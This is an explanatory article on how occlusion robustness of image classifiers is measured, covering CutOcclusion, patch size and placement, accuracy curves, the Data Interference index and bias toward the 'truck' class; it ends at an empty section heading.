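# Measuring how well image classifiers withstand occlusion, and separating robustness from other causes of error

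## Why accuracy on occluded images does not by itself measure robustness

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Occlusion is the hiding of part of the pictured object, either by something else in the scene or by a patch added to the picture afterwards. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) shows three photographs of cats, one partly hidden by a suitcase, one by another cat and one by a boot. Classifiers can often still label such pictures correctly, but their accuracy usually falls as more of the object is hidden. This matters for uses such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

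Researchers commonly measure how well a classifier withstands occlusion by pasting a rectangle on each test image and reporting the resulting accuracy. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022), in *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, call this procedure CutOcclusion. The score is easy to compute, but it combines errors from several causes, some of which have little to do with how the classifier handles a hidden object.

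### Classifiers and their accuracy

Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values. They are trained on labelled images by adjusting these values until the outputs mostly match the labels. Much occlusion research uses the same few image collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that include cats, trucks and ships. CIFAR-100 is similar but has 100 classes. The most common version of ImageNet has 1.3 million larger pictures in 1,000 classes.

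Training accuracy is the share of training images that the network labels correctly. Test accuracy is the same share on images that played no part in training. The generalisation gap is the difference between them:

generalisation gap = training accuracy − test accuracy

A network that labels 99% of its training images and 90% of its test images correctly has a gap of 9 percentage points. A wide gap is the usual sign of overfitting, meaning the network has learned accidental details of the training images, such as the sofa behind one cat, that do not help it label new ones.

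Test accuracy predicts performance in use only if the pictures in use resemble the training pictures. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a network that learns from photographs of dogs and then must label drawings of dogs. The correct label is the same, but the pixels are very different, and the network will probably fail. A photograph with a black rectangle across the middle is also a shifted input if no training photograph had one.

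Occlusion studies often use two network designs. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters over the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge, wherever it occurs, and later layers combine these responses to detect larger shapes. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into equal squares and turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that the network processes much as a language model processes a word. Any token can influence any other from the first layer on, whereas a CNN starts by combining neighbouring pixels.

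Training methods also differ, and mixed-sample augmentation, which trains a network on combinations of two images, directly affects occlusion tests. MixUp blends the two images like a double exposure, CutMix pastes a rectangle from one onto the other, and FMix pastes irregular shapes. The label usually follows the proportions, so an image whose area is 70% cat photograph and 30% truck photograph is labelled 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck. *OA-CutMix* (Nauen, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes CutMix as the de facto standard among these methods. Many networks have therefore been trained on images with pasted rectangles and many others have not, so occluding test images with a rectangle is already an uneven test.

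### What lowers accuracy under a patch

The most obvious cause of lower accuracy under occlusion is lost information. If a box covers the only markings that distinguish two species of bird, no classifier can tell from the rest of the picture which species it shows. Kassaw and colleagues point out that even an optimal model might lose accuracy for this reason, so they call a model robust if its accuracy does not fall much faster than necessary.

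A patch also adds something to the picture, which may resemble a feature of another class. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of ImageNet pictures at random until half of each picture was gone. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A grid of black squares looks somewhat like a crossword. Lost information does not explain this shift well, because ResNet-50's predictions changed rapidly even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first.

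Even a patch that resembles nothing in particular makes a picture unlike the training data, which can greatly reduce accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, not far above the 0.1% expected from blind guessing. They then trained the same design from scratch on pictures with the same damage, and it reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for that accuracy, so lost information can explain at most about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost. The other 63 or so were lost because the damaged pictures looked unlike its training data.

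Those proportions do not apply when a solid box covers part of the image. Removing scattered pixels leaves a coarse sample of the whole object, but a box can hide the one part that identifies it. The experiment also does not separate errors caused by unfamiliar input from errors caused by resemblance to another class, because training on damaged pictures removes both. The pattern of errors can still help distinguish the two causes, since resemblance pushes errors towards particular classes and unfamiliarity need not.

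Finally, some of the error has nothing to do with the patch. A weak or overfitted network has low test accuracy even on uncovered images, which also lowers its score on occluded ones. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett showed this by testing the same networks on typical CIFAR-100 images and on "tail" images, unusual ones that a network labels correctly only if a particular matching image was in its training set. The networks were less accurate on the tail images even before occlusion. As a result, the networks' CutOcclusion scores were much lower on the tail images, indicating much less robustness, although accuracy fell at the same rate in both groups.

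Suppose one classifier's accuracy falls from 90% on clean images to 60% on occluded ones, and another's falls from 60% to 40%. Both keep two thirds of their clean accuracy, but their accuracy on occluded images differs by 20 points.

Models that are more accurate on clean pictures are not always more resistant to occlusion. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) compared several CLIP-type models, which learn by matching pictures to captions, on 18 classes of military vehicle. PE-Core-ViT-B labelled 70.5% of the unobstructed vehicles correctly, and CLIPA-ViT-L labelled 55.6% correctly. But CLIPA-ViT-L scored higher, 65.1% against 56.0%, on a normalised measure of how well accuracy holds up as occlusion increases, averaged over five patterns of occlusion. CLIPA-ViT-L is more than three times the size of PE-Core-ViT-B and was trained differently, so the comparison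 does not explain why the order reversed.

Once all these causes are set aside, the remaining errors come from how the network uses the visible part of the image. Suppose a box hides a cat's ears but leaves the whiskers, paws and tail in view, which is still plenty of evidence for "cat". A network that gets the label wrong because it depended on the ears makes poor use of that evidence, and only this kind of error is a failure of occlusion robustness in the strict sense.

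The definition is arguably too narrow, because real occluders also distract classifiers. Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, treat distraction and lost information as the two root causes of the difficulty. They covered parts of photographs of 196 kinds of car with plain grey or with cut-outs of foliage, smoke and rubble. Foliage and rubble lowered accuracy more than grey did. They also mapped the regions that most influenced the network's output. These regions stayed on the visible parts of the car under grey but often moved onto the occluder under foliage and rubble.

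For a traffic camera behind a hedge, that sort of distraction is a real fault, because the leaves will be there in use. The outline of a black rectangle is an artefact of the test, so the errors it causes are weak evidence of how the classifier would cope with a hedge. The objection is therefore a good argument against ignoring how real occluders look, but a much weaker one against discounting how artificial occluders look.

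### The cat, the truck and the box

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett illustrate the difficulty with an example they call oversimplified. Two models sort pictures into cats and trucks. Model A identifies cats solely by their pointy ears, while model B uses the whole animal. If something hides the ears, model A fails but model B normally still identifies the cat, so model B is more robust.

Now suppose a large rectangle hides the ears. Its horizontal and vertical edges are strongly associated with trucks, and model B answers "truck". Both models now make the same mistake, but for different reasons. Model A fails because the one feature it depends on is hidden, while model B still has the features it needs but the rectangle has added a misleading one. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett would still count model B as robust to occlusion, and CutOcclusion cannot distinguish the two cases.

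The choice of a truck reflects a result in *On Pitfalls of Measuring Occlusion Robustness through Data Distortion* (Marcu, 2022), which examined which wrong labels became more frequent when a rectangle covered part of a CIFAR-10 image. For networks trained normally or with MixUp, the label was "Truck".

This confusion can hide a difference between models or even reverse their ranking. Suppose we paste a box at a random place on each of 100 cat pictures. Model A fails on the 30 pictures where the box covers the ears, and model B answers "truck" on the 50 where the box's edges are prominent enough. Model A then scores 70% and model B 50%. Someone choosing a classifier for a garden camera, where branches sometimes hide the cat, would pick model A based on these scores. But branches do not have the outline of a truck, so if they cover the ears equally often, model A still scores 70% while model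 B gets nearly every picture right.

The numbers are made up, but the ranking can be wrong whenever the box's edges affect some models more than others. If the edges lowered every model's accuracy by the same number of points, all the scores would be too low but the ranking would not change. This is why Marcu considers CutOcclusion misleading especially in studies that compare models. Misreading the score can also lead a developer to the wrong fix. A developer who sees model B's 50% might add pasted rectangles to its training data. The score would probably rise because the model would have been trained on rectangles, but its accuracy on objects behind branches might not change.

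### When the occluders are known

Sometimes there is no need to separate the causes of error. If only a small, known set of objects can block the view, one can measure accuracy with those objects in the test images. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett say that this "could be safer" than their own general measure, citing industrial and clinical settings, where only certain objects are likely to block the subject. A surgical instrument that makes a classifier fail is a problem whether it hides the relevant tissue or resembles something else. The user needs to know the total error, and correcting for the effect of the instrument's appearance would understate the danger.

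In July 2020 NIST, the US standards institute, published a test of how face masks affect 89 commercial face recognition algorithms, all developed before the pandemic. The algorithms had to decide whether two photographs show the same person, which is not classification in the sense used so far, but the logic of the test is the same. NIST drew digital masks onto faces from a set of about 6 million photographs, in nine variants of shape, colour and nose coverage. The masks raised the rate at which the most accurate algorithms failed to match a person from about 0.3% to about 5%, and many otherwise competitive algorithms failed in 20% to 50% of cases. Black masks caused more errors than light blue ones. A study of occlusion robustness alone would need to remove this colour effect, but an airport whose passengers wear black masks needs to know about it.

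Driving is another case, because what settles on a camera lens is fairly predictable. *Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) adds simulated dirt, water blur, scratches and soiling to the camera images in nuScenes, a public dataset of recordings from car sensors. Dirt and water blur have three levels of severity, so a developer can see how quickly a system's performance drops as the lens gets dirtier.

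A direct test is reliable only to the extent that it imitates occluders realistically and covers the ones the classifier will encounter. NIST cautioned that its masks were digital creations and that it had not been able to study colour fully, and it advised users to test their algorithm in their own work environment. Results for one occluder may also not hold for a similar one. NIST's round masks, for example, generally caused fewer errors than its wide ones. On an open street or in a forest, nobody can list all the possible occluders. For such settings, where little is known about the occluders, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett propose iOcclusion, which compares the generalisation gap on occluded images with the gap on clean ones.

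## How the occluded test images are made and scored

CutOcclusion needs only a trained network and a set of labelled test images. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an occluder: its fill, shape, size, position and number of pieces.
2. Paste it over each test image and keep the original label.
3. Run the network on the altered images and compute the share it labels correctly.
4. Repeat with new random positions, and with other networks trained in the same way from different random seeds, then average the results.

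A random seed fixes a network's starting values and the random choices made during its training, so two networks of the same design trained on the same images with different seeds still differ a little.

Researchers have the most freedom in choosing the occluder. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett note that the test has no standard form, because the size and position of the patch vary between studies. They themselves used very large patches that could extend past the edge of the image when finding out which wrong labels a patch produces, but kept the whole patch inside the image when comparing the scores of different models.

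### Early versions of the test

Fawzi and Frossard (2016), in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, placed three black rectangles on photographs of faces. They drew the rectangles at random, with a rule that made a large total area less likely than a small one. Their general measure of robustness uses the network's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the correct label:

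robustness = average confidence in the correct label, over images and random alterations

Confidence and accuracy can differ widely. A network that always gives the correct person a probability of 51% has an accuracy of 100%, but its confidence score is only 0.51.

Fawzi and Frossard reported this average for geometric distortions. For faces, they showed only occluders that caused errors. Their program started from random rectangles and moved them in small random steps, favouring positions where the network was likely to be wrong. Fairly small rectangles were enough to change the network's answer, often by covering the nose. This kind of search finds occluders that cause errors, but it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary occluder would cause one.

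Chun, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, placed a black square at the centre of every test image. Its side was half the image's width, so it covered a quarter of the area. They reported the error rate, which is the percentage of images mislabelled. A large CNN with ordinary training mislabelled 16.45% of clean CIFAR-100 images and 72.19% of occluded ones. The same design trained with Cutout, which sets a randomly placed square of each training image to zero, mislabelled 16.53% of the clean images and 27.00% of the occluded ones.

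Part of this improvement may come from training on similar square holes. For ImageNet, Chun and colleagues followed the training scheme in *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019), which uses a Cutout square 112 pixels wide, the same width as the test square. Cutout lowered the error on occluded ImageNet pictures from 46.01% to 29.72%, but we can't tell from this test how much of that gain would carry over to a different occluder.

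*Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong et al., 2017) covered parts of CIFAR-10 test images with rectangles of random pixel values, ranging from wide to tall. With half the image covered, an ordinary network had an error rate of 75.04%, compared with 56.36% for a network that had also trained on images with such rectangles. The training rectangles covered at most 40% of the image but had the same kind of fill, so the test measured robustness to a larger occluder than the network had seen, but not to a different fill.

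Yun and colleagues offer some evidence that familiarity with the fill is not the whole explanation. They tested ImageNet networks on images with a black square in the centre and, separately, on images with a black border around a visible central square. CutMix networks, which train on images with rectangles pasted in from other photographs and never on black patches, did almost as well as Cutout networks. The pasted rectangles had still prepared them for the straight edges, though.

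The size of the central square can be misleading, because the same side length can hide different shares of the image in the two tests. Yun and colleagues varied the side from 0 to 224 pixels, the full width of the image. At 112 pixels, the central patch hides 25% of the image and the border hides 75%.

The number of occluded regions also affects the results. Some tests, such as PatchDrop, divide the image into a grid and remove a fraction of the squares. When Marcu and Prügel-Bennett computed iOcclusion with one rectangle, they found it hard to distinguish networks trained with CutMix from those trained with FMix. Removing several squares of a 4 by 4 grid gave results closer to those with irregular masks, so robustness to one large patch is a poor predictor of robustness to several smaller ones.

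### Nominal size and hidden area

*Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017) describes a common way to place a square patch, which is to centre it on a randomly chosen pixel of the image. Part of the square may then fall outside the image, so the patch can hide much less than its full area. In training, the Cutout experiments got good results only when this was allowed, probably because the network needs some images that are mostly visible. In a test, this placement makes the amount of occlusion uncertain.

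A 24 by 24 pixel box that lies fully inside a 32 by 32 image hides 576 of its 1,024 pixels, or 56%. If the box is centred on a corner of the image, only a 12 by 12 piece of it overlaps the image, hiding 144 pixels, or 14%. If the centre is placed uniformly at random over the image, the box lies fully inside only about one time in sixteen, and it hides about 37% of the image on average.

A researcher who reports these results as accuracy "at 56% occlusion" therefore makes the network look more robust than it is. The same network will score lower if the box is kept entirely inside the image. The nominal size describes only the box, so researchers need to count the covered pixels in each image to find the occluded share. They also need to report more than the average share, because accuracy on a mixture of light and heavy occlusion that averages 37% may differ from accuracy when 37% of every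 image is covered.

Using several boxes adds a further error because they can overlap. Fong and Vedaldi (2019), in *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification*, point out that a grid of separate squares defines the amount of occlusion more precisely. In one of their training settings, they placed six 84 by 84 pixel squares at random on a 224 by 224 image. Their areas add up to 84% of the image, but because the squares can overlap and extend past the image's edges, they hide only about 51% on average.

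Keeping the box inside the image fixes the hidden area but restricts where the box can go. A 24 by 24 box that must fit in a 32 by 32 image always covers the central 16 by 16 pixels. Fong and Vedaldi note that photographers tend to centre their subject, so such a box nearly always covers the middle of the object. A box that may overhang the edge often leaves the middle visible. The two placements would therefore test different things even if they hid the same number of pixels.

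### Share of the image, the object or the salient content

"Half occluded" can refer to at least three quantities:

- the share of the image hidden: covered pixels divided by all pixels
- the share of the object hidden: covered object pixels divided by all object pixels
- the share of salient content hidden: the importance of the covered pixels divided by the total importance of all pixels, where importance comes from a map of what influences the classifier

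Suppose a cat fills 40% of a photograph and a box covers 25% of it. Depending on its position, the box hides anywhere from none of the cat to 62.5% of it. The share of the image covered is easy to compute, but it is a poor guide to how much of the object is hidden in any one picture. The share of the object hidden is closer to what people usually mean by occlusion, but computing it requires an outline of the object, and ordinary classification datasets provide only a label for each image.

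Researchers sometimes switch between the fraction of the image covered and the fraction of the object covered without saying so. Gijzen and colleagues define severity as the fraction of the image affected, yet they describe 90% occlusion as leaving 10% of the object visible. The two fractions may be close on average if the masks spread evenly over the image, but they can differ a lot in any one image.

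Neither share accounts for the fact that some parts of an object are more informative than others. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a widely used way to find the pixels that matter to a CNN. The network's last convolutional layer produces a stack of small maps, each recording where one filter responded. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a class, such as "cat", would change if the values in a map rose slightly. The average of these changes is the map's weight. The method then adds the weighted maps and replaces negative values with zero:

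importance = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₖAₖ)

Here A₁ to Aₖ are the maps and w₁ to wₖ their weights. Enlarging the result to the size of the image gives a heat map of the regions that support "cat". The heat map is coarse. In a standard ResNet-50 the last maps are 7 by 7, so each value represents a block of 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Fong and Vedaldi chose a different method for their masks partly because Grad-CAM works only at the last convolutional layer.

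For iOcclusion, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett rank the pixels by importance and cover a fixed percentage of them. For each batch of images, they randomly choose whether to cover the most or the least important pixels, since some networks may depend more on the object and others on its surroundings. Marcu had previously covered only the most important pixels. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett estimate that, for five networks at six levels of occlusion, using these masks emits 1.04 kg of CO₂ equivalent, compared with 0.05 kg for randomly placed masks.

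A more serious difficulty is that the heat map depends on the network. A box over a cat's ears might hide 90% of the salient content for model A, which identifies cats by their ears, but the same box might hide only 15% for model B, which uses the whole animal. If each network's own heat map determines its masks, the networks are also tested on different pictures. Using one reference network's map for all of them would keep the pictures the same, but the test would be hardest for networks that depend on the same regions as the reference.

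### The accuracy curve and the area under it

A single level of occlusion gives a single point. Researchers often test several levels, plot accuracy against the share hidden, and summarise the curve by the area under it. Gijzen and colleagues use this formula, where p₀ to pₙ are equally spaced levels of occlusion and Acc(p) is the accuracy at level p:

area = (1/n) × Σ [Acc(pᵢ) + Acc(pᵢ₊₁)] / 2, summed from i = 0 to n − 1

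Each term is the mean accuracy at two neighbouring levels, and the formula averages these means over the n intervals. Here are two invented models:

| Share of image hidden | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 70% |
| 20% | 80% | 65% |
| 40% | 60% | 55% |
| 60% | 30% | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 30% |

For model C the area is (85 + 70 + 45 + 20) / 4 = 55. For model D it is (67.5 + 60 + 52.5 + 40) / 4 = 55. The areas are equal, but the curves cross between 40% and 60% occlusion. Model C is 15 points better when 20% of the image is hidden, and model D is 20 points better when 60% is hidden.

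The tie also depends on the highest occlusion level tested. If that level were 40%, model C would have an area of 77.5 and model D an area of 63.75. The formula gives every interval the same weight, which rarely matches actual use. If four in five pictures had 20% hidden and the rest had 60% hidden, model C would label 70% of them correctly and model D 62%.

The area under the curve, like the score at a single occlusion level, partly depends on a model's accuracy on clean images, so some studies normalise the curve to reduce this effect. Publishing the full curve alongside any summary score lets readers see where the ranking of two models reverses and choose the range of occlusion relevant to them.

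### Random variation and the effect of the fill

Before reading anything into a difference between two scores, one needs to know how much they vary by chance. Fawzi and Frossard give a bound for their average confidence, which also holds for accuracy. To be within t of the true average with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to test M randomly drawn images, where

M ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

With 10,000 images, the size of the CIFAR test sets, the result is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true value with 95% probability. Fawzi and Frossard also state that if the occluders do not depend on the image, the number of images times the number of masks per image can replace M. This cannot be right in general, because testing a network with ten thousand masks on one photograph would measure its accuracy on that photograph very precisely but give almost no information about its accuracy on other photographs.

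The bound also leaves out differences between training runs, which can be larger. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett trained five networks with CutMix and five with FMix. When patterned patches covered 30% of each CIFAR-10 image, the CutMix networks scored 76.56% ± 6.36 and the FMix networks 78.00% ± 0.45. A researcher who trained only one network with each method could easily have found CutMix ahead.

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett then compared black patches with patches taken from another dataset's images, and found that the fill alone could change the scores by more than such margins. The table lists the scores for the patterned patches beside those that Marcu reported for plain ones. Both sets of tests used the same network design, hid 30% of the image and always kept the patch fully inside it.

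| Training method | Plain patch, accuracy | Patterned patch, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.6% ± 2.3 | 48.0% ± 0.5 |
| MixUp | 52.6% ± 1.8 | 58.7% ± 1.0 |
| CutMix | 82.4% ± 1.6 | 76.6% ± 6.4 |
| FMix | 82.7% ± 0.3 | 78.0% ± 0.5 |

These figures come from two papers, so small differences could have other causes, but the main pattern is too large for that. With the patterned patch, ordinary networks scored about 7 points higher and FMix networks almost 5 points lower. The order of the four methods stayed the same, but FMix's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 42 points to 30. Subtracting a fixed penalty for the patch could not correct this, because the fill moved the scores in opposite directions.

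A patterned fill does not always help an ordinary network. In an earlier experiment, Gijzen and colleagues trained a vision transformer on clean photographs of 29 kinds of tank, then tested it with occluders that had different fills. The area under its accuracy curve was 36.5 with plain grey, 28.0 with smoke, 25.9 with vegetation and 23.9 with rubble. The test set had only 41 pictures, so one picture changes the accuracy at any occlusion level by 2.4 points, and the order of the three textures is uncertain. The gap between grey and rubble is more convincing, and it is the opposite of the change for ordinary networks on CIFAR-10.

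## Detecting when the patch itself causes the errors

The wrong labels a network assigns to occluded images give some indication of what caused the errors, which we can't determine from a lower score alone. If a patch only removes information, the network should mostly confuse similar classes, for example by labeling a cat with hidden ears as a dog. If the patch looks like part of a truck, the network should label cats, frogs and ships alike as trucks.

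Hooker and colleagues separated errors caused by lost information from those caused by unfamiliar input by retraining on damaged pictures. Marcu points out that an occlusion study can't do this, because retraining would change the model being studied. Any trained network's wrong predictions, however, are available without extra computation.

### Counting the wrong labels

For each class, Marcu counted the test images of other classes that the network assigned to it, with and without occlusion, and subtracted the clean count from the occluded count. If a network labels 40 non-truck images "truck" when they are clean and 900 when they are occluded, the increase for "truck" is 860. A large increase for a single class suggests that the patch adds something the network associates with that class.

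Marcu used this method to find the preference for "truck" in CIFAR-10 networks trained normally or with MixUp. On each dataset, at least one of the three mixed-sample methods produced networks that showed no such preference. Marcu concedes that the raw counts are not a rigorous account of the bias and do not measure how much stronger it is in one model than another.

### The Data Interference index

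Marcu and Prügel-Bennett condense these counts into a single number, the Data Interference (DI) index. It measures how consistently a distortion pushes a model's errors towards one class. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train several copies of the model, and count each copy's wrong predictions of each class on clean and on distorted images.
2. Subtract the clean count from the distorted count, and keep only the increases.
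3. Find the class whose increase dominates across the copies.
4. Multiply that class's share of all the increases by the size of its own increase.

There is more than one way to write these steps as a formula. The version below measures size relative to the number of test images per class, which gives values close to the reference values that Marcu and Prügel-Bennett report for errors with no preferred class:

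DI = average over the copies of (I / T) × (I / n)

Here I is the increase for the dominant class, T is the sum of the increases over all classes, and n is the number of test images per class.

Suppose there are three classes with 100 test images each, and two trained copies of a model. The table shows how often each copy wrongly predicts each class.

| | Cat | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1, clean | 10 | 10 | 10 |
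| Copy 1, occluded | 15 | 70 | 20 |
| Copy 1, increase | 5 | 60 | 10 |
| Copy 2, clean | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Copy 2, occluded | 22 | 48 | 5 |
| Copy 2, increase | 10 | 40 | 0 |

Copy 2 wrongly predicts "ship" less often under occlusion, so its increase for that class counts as zero. "Truck" has the largest increase in both copies. For copy 1 the result is (60 / 75) × (60 / 100) = 0.48, and for copy 2 it is (40 / 50) × (40 / 100) = 0.32. The index is the average, 0.40.

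Suppose copy 2 had 40 extra errors for "ship" and none for "truck". "Truck" would still have the largest total increase, but copy 2 would add nothing to the index, which would fall to 0.24. The index is lower when the class with the most extra errors changes from copy to copy, as it should be, because such a pattern may be an accident of training.

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett used five copies of each model, and their published code needs several runs to compute the index. The code can apply black patches or patches from other images, and either kind can stay inside the image or extend past its edge. It can also shuffle pieces of the image.

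### Results for black patches

These are the values for CIFAR-10, with two reference values for comparison:

| Networks or reference | DI index |
|---|---|
| CutMix training, black patches | 2.20 |
| Ordinary training, black patches | 1.25 |
| FMix training, black patches | 0.11 |
| Errors assigned to classes at random | about 0.10 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.09 |

The reference values are what one would expect if errors were spread evenly over the classes. With ten classes, each receives a tenth of the errors. Even if the network labels every image wrongly, the increase for each class is then at most the number of images per class, so the index is at most 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Random variation in how the errors are spread can raise it slightly.

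The FMix networks are close to this level, while the ordinary networks are at more than ten times this level. The patch therefore seems to have pushed the ordinary networks' errors towards one class much more than those of the FMix networks. Some of FMix's large advantage on CutOcclusion probably comes from this difference.

More surprisingly, CutMix networks have a higher index than ordinary networks. Training on images with pasted rectangles might be expected to make them less sensitive to straight edges, and Marcu describes them as not highly sensitive to the edges of a CutOcclusion patch.

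The size of the patches may explain part of the disagreement. By the formula above, an index of 2.20 requires one class to gain wrong predictions on at least 22% of the test images. But with a plain patch over 30% of the image, Marcu's CutMix networks mislabelled only about 18% of the images in total. The index must therefore come from heavier occlusion, which fits the very large patches that Marcu and Prügel-Bennett used to examine wrong labels. CutMix networks are trained on many images with pasted rectangles, but never on images that are mostly black. They may classify images with a moderate patch well and still favour one class when the patch covers most of the image.

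The network without augmentation is therefore not always the one at a disadvantage. Correcting for the patch by raising only the ordinary networks' scores could make the comparison with CutMix less fair.

The effect also depends on the dataset. Marcu reports the bias for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, all datasets of natural images. The evidence is less clear for FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. Marcu first states that ordinary networks favoured one class on every dataset, but then notes that only MixUp networks showed a visible bias on FashionMNIST when the patches were uniform. The second statement is more specific and probably safer to rely on.

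### Why the errors fall on "truck"

Marcu attributes the preference for "truck" to the patch's straight edges. A truck's body is roughly a box, and few other CIFAR-10 classes have that outline.

Alternatively, these networks may label anything unfamiliar "truck". If so, the edges would be irrelevant, and any severe distortion would produce the same answer. Gaussian noise, which adds random variation to pixel values, produced no strong preference for one class, which is evidence against this explanation. It doesn't rule the explanation out, because a network may respond differently to fine noise and a large solid shape even if both are unfamiliar.

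Marcu also covered CIFAR-10 images with parts of CIFAR-100 images, using a different dataset so that no picture would belong to two CIFAR-10 classes. Networks trained with one or three fixed irregular masks still mostly predicted "truck". The patch's straight edges can explain this result, but a black fill cannot. About a tenth of CIFAR-100's classes are vehicles, too few to explain why the networks predicted "truck" so often.

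Marcu and Prügel-Bennett then removed "truck" from the dataset and retrained the networks, and the extra errors moved to another class. This experiment used textured patches, so it does not directly show what would happen with black ones. But it suggests that the problem does not come from something unusual in the truck pictures, such as a few bad labels. When the class that best matches the patch is missing, the network appears to predict the next best match. Deleting or relabelling the class that receives the extra errors would therefore not remove the bias from the test.

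The move to another class is consistent with the edge explanation but doesn't prove it, because a network with a default answer for unfamiliar pictures would also switch to another class once "truck" was gone. A more direct test would compare straight edges with curved or blurred ones while keeping the patch's fill and area the same.

### Differences between architectures

Most of Marcu's networks were 18-layer residual networks, CNNs with shortcut connections that let information skip some layers. VGG-16, an older CNN design without these shortcuts, also showed a biased pattern of wrong labels when black patches covered CIFAR-10 images, so the shortcuts are not the cause of the bias.

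Marcu and Prügel-Bennett calculated the index for several architectures, but they do not clearly name the distortion they used in that comparison. Those values may not be comparable with the black-patch results, because a patch's fill and size can both change the errors. A fair comparison would use the same patches, training data and augmentation for every architecture. Augmentation matters because the index differs by a factor of 20 between CutMix and FMix networks of the same architecture.

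### Shuffled tiles and shape bias

The same problem affects a common test of whether a network identifies objects by shape or by texture. The test cuts each image into square tiles and rearranges them. This destroys a cat's overall shape, for example, but leaves most of its fur intact within the tiles. Researchers usually take a large fall in accuracy as a sign that the network depends on shape, and a small fall as a sign that it depends on texture.

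But shuffling also adds information, because an abrupt straight edge appears wherever two tiles that were not originally neighbours meet. A 4 by 4 grid has three internal boundaries in each direction, so shuffling its tiles adds a regular pattern of artificial edges.

Suppose two networks both rely entirely on texture and label 90% of clean images correctly. On shuffled images, the first scores 80%. The second scores 50%, because the edges created by shuffling make it mislabel another 30% of the images as "truck". Neither network uses shape, but the usual interpretation of these scores is that the second depends on it much more.

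Marcu and Prügel-Bennett applied the DI index to shuffled images and concluded that current methods of identifying shape bias are biased. Accuracy on shuffled images can fall because shape is lost or because edges are added, and we can't separate the two causes from accuracy alone.

Data augmentation that makes a network less sensitive to straight edges could reduce its losses on shuffled images. Researchers might then conclude that the augmentation had increased the network's reliance on texture, when it had only made the network less sensitive to the boundaries between tiles.

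### What the index can miss

The index combines two things: how concentrated the extra errors are and how many there are. If s is the dominant class's share of the extra errors, then I = s × T, and the formula for one copy becomes:

DI = s² × T / n

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class. If a patch causes 5,000 extra errors and half of them fall on "truck", the index is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. If another model makes 500 extra errors, with half again on "truck", its index is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The second value is close to the reference for random errors, although the errors are just as concentrated on "truck". A low index can mean either that the errors are not concentrated on any class or that there are few of them. FMix networks generally do well under occlusion, so having few errors could account for part of their low index. Reporting s and T separately would distinguish the two cases.

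The index also has no threshold above which it shows that a test is unfair. The reference values indicate roughly where a preference becomes distinguishable from chance, but they don't measure how many points of accuracy the model lost because of the patch, so an index of 1.25 can't be used to correct a CutOcclusion score. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett intend the index for comparing models, but some of their results vary widely between runs, so a small difference between two models may mean little.

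Comparisons between datasets are harder still, because the scale depends on the number of classes. With 5,000 extra errors on the 10,000 test images, an index of 1.25 means that half the errors fall on one class in CIFAR-10, but only about 16% do in CIFAR-100. There is also some doubt about the published scale, because the formula above limits the index to 9 on a dataset with ten equally large classes. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett list FashionMNIST values between 28 and 61 for some other types of patch. Those values must use a different unit or scaling, so they are not comparable with the CIFAR-10 results.

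Fine-grained labels can hide a bias. ImageNet, for example, has separate classes for fire engines, garbage trucks, tow trucks and several similar vehicles, so if a patch looks like a generic truck, the errors may spread over all of them. Splitting the same number of errors evenly between two classes instead of one cuts the index to a quarter, and splitting them among five, to a twenty-fifth. One way to avoid relying on a single class is to compare the full distribution of predicted labels before and after occlusion, as some studies of missingness bias do.

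An occluder's appearance can also cause errors without resembling any class, as rubble may have done in the tests by Gijzen and colleagues. Suppose rubble causes extra errors on 40% of test images in a dataset of 196 kinds of car. If half of those errors fall on one kind, the index is 19.6. If they spread evenly over 20 kinds, the index is only about 0.2, although the loss of accuracy is the same. A low index is therefore not evidence that an occluder's appearance does no harm.

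A high value can also mislead, because lost information may favour one class too. If a box hides the feature that distinguishes a rare bird from a common one, a classifier may reasonably predict the common bird every time. The index would then rise even though the box resembles neither species. One can check for this by grouping the extra errors by true class. Lost detail is a plausible cause if nearly all the new "truck" errors come from cars, but the patch itself is more likely if frogs, cats and ships contribute as well.

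## Correcting for the gap between training and test accuracy

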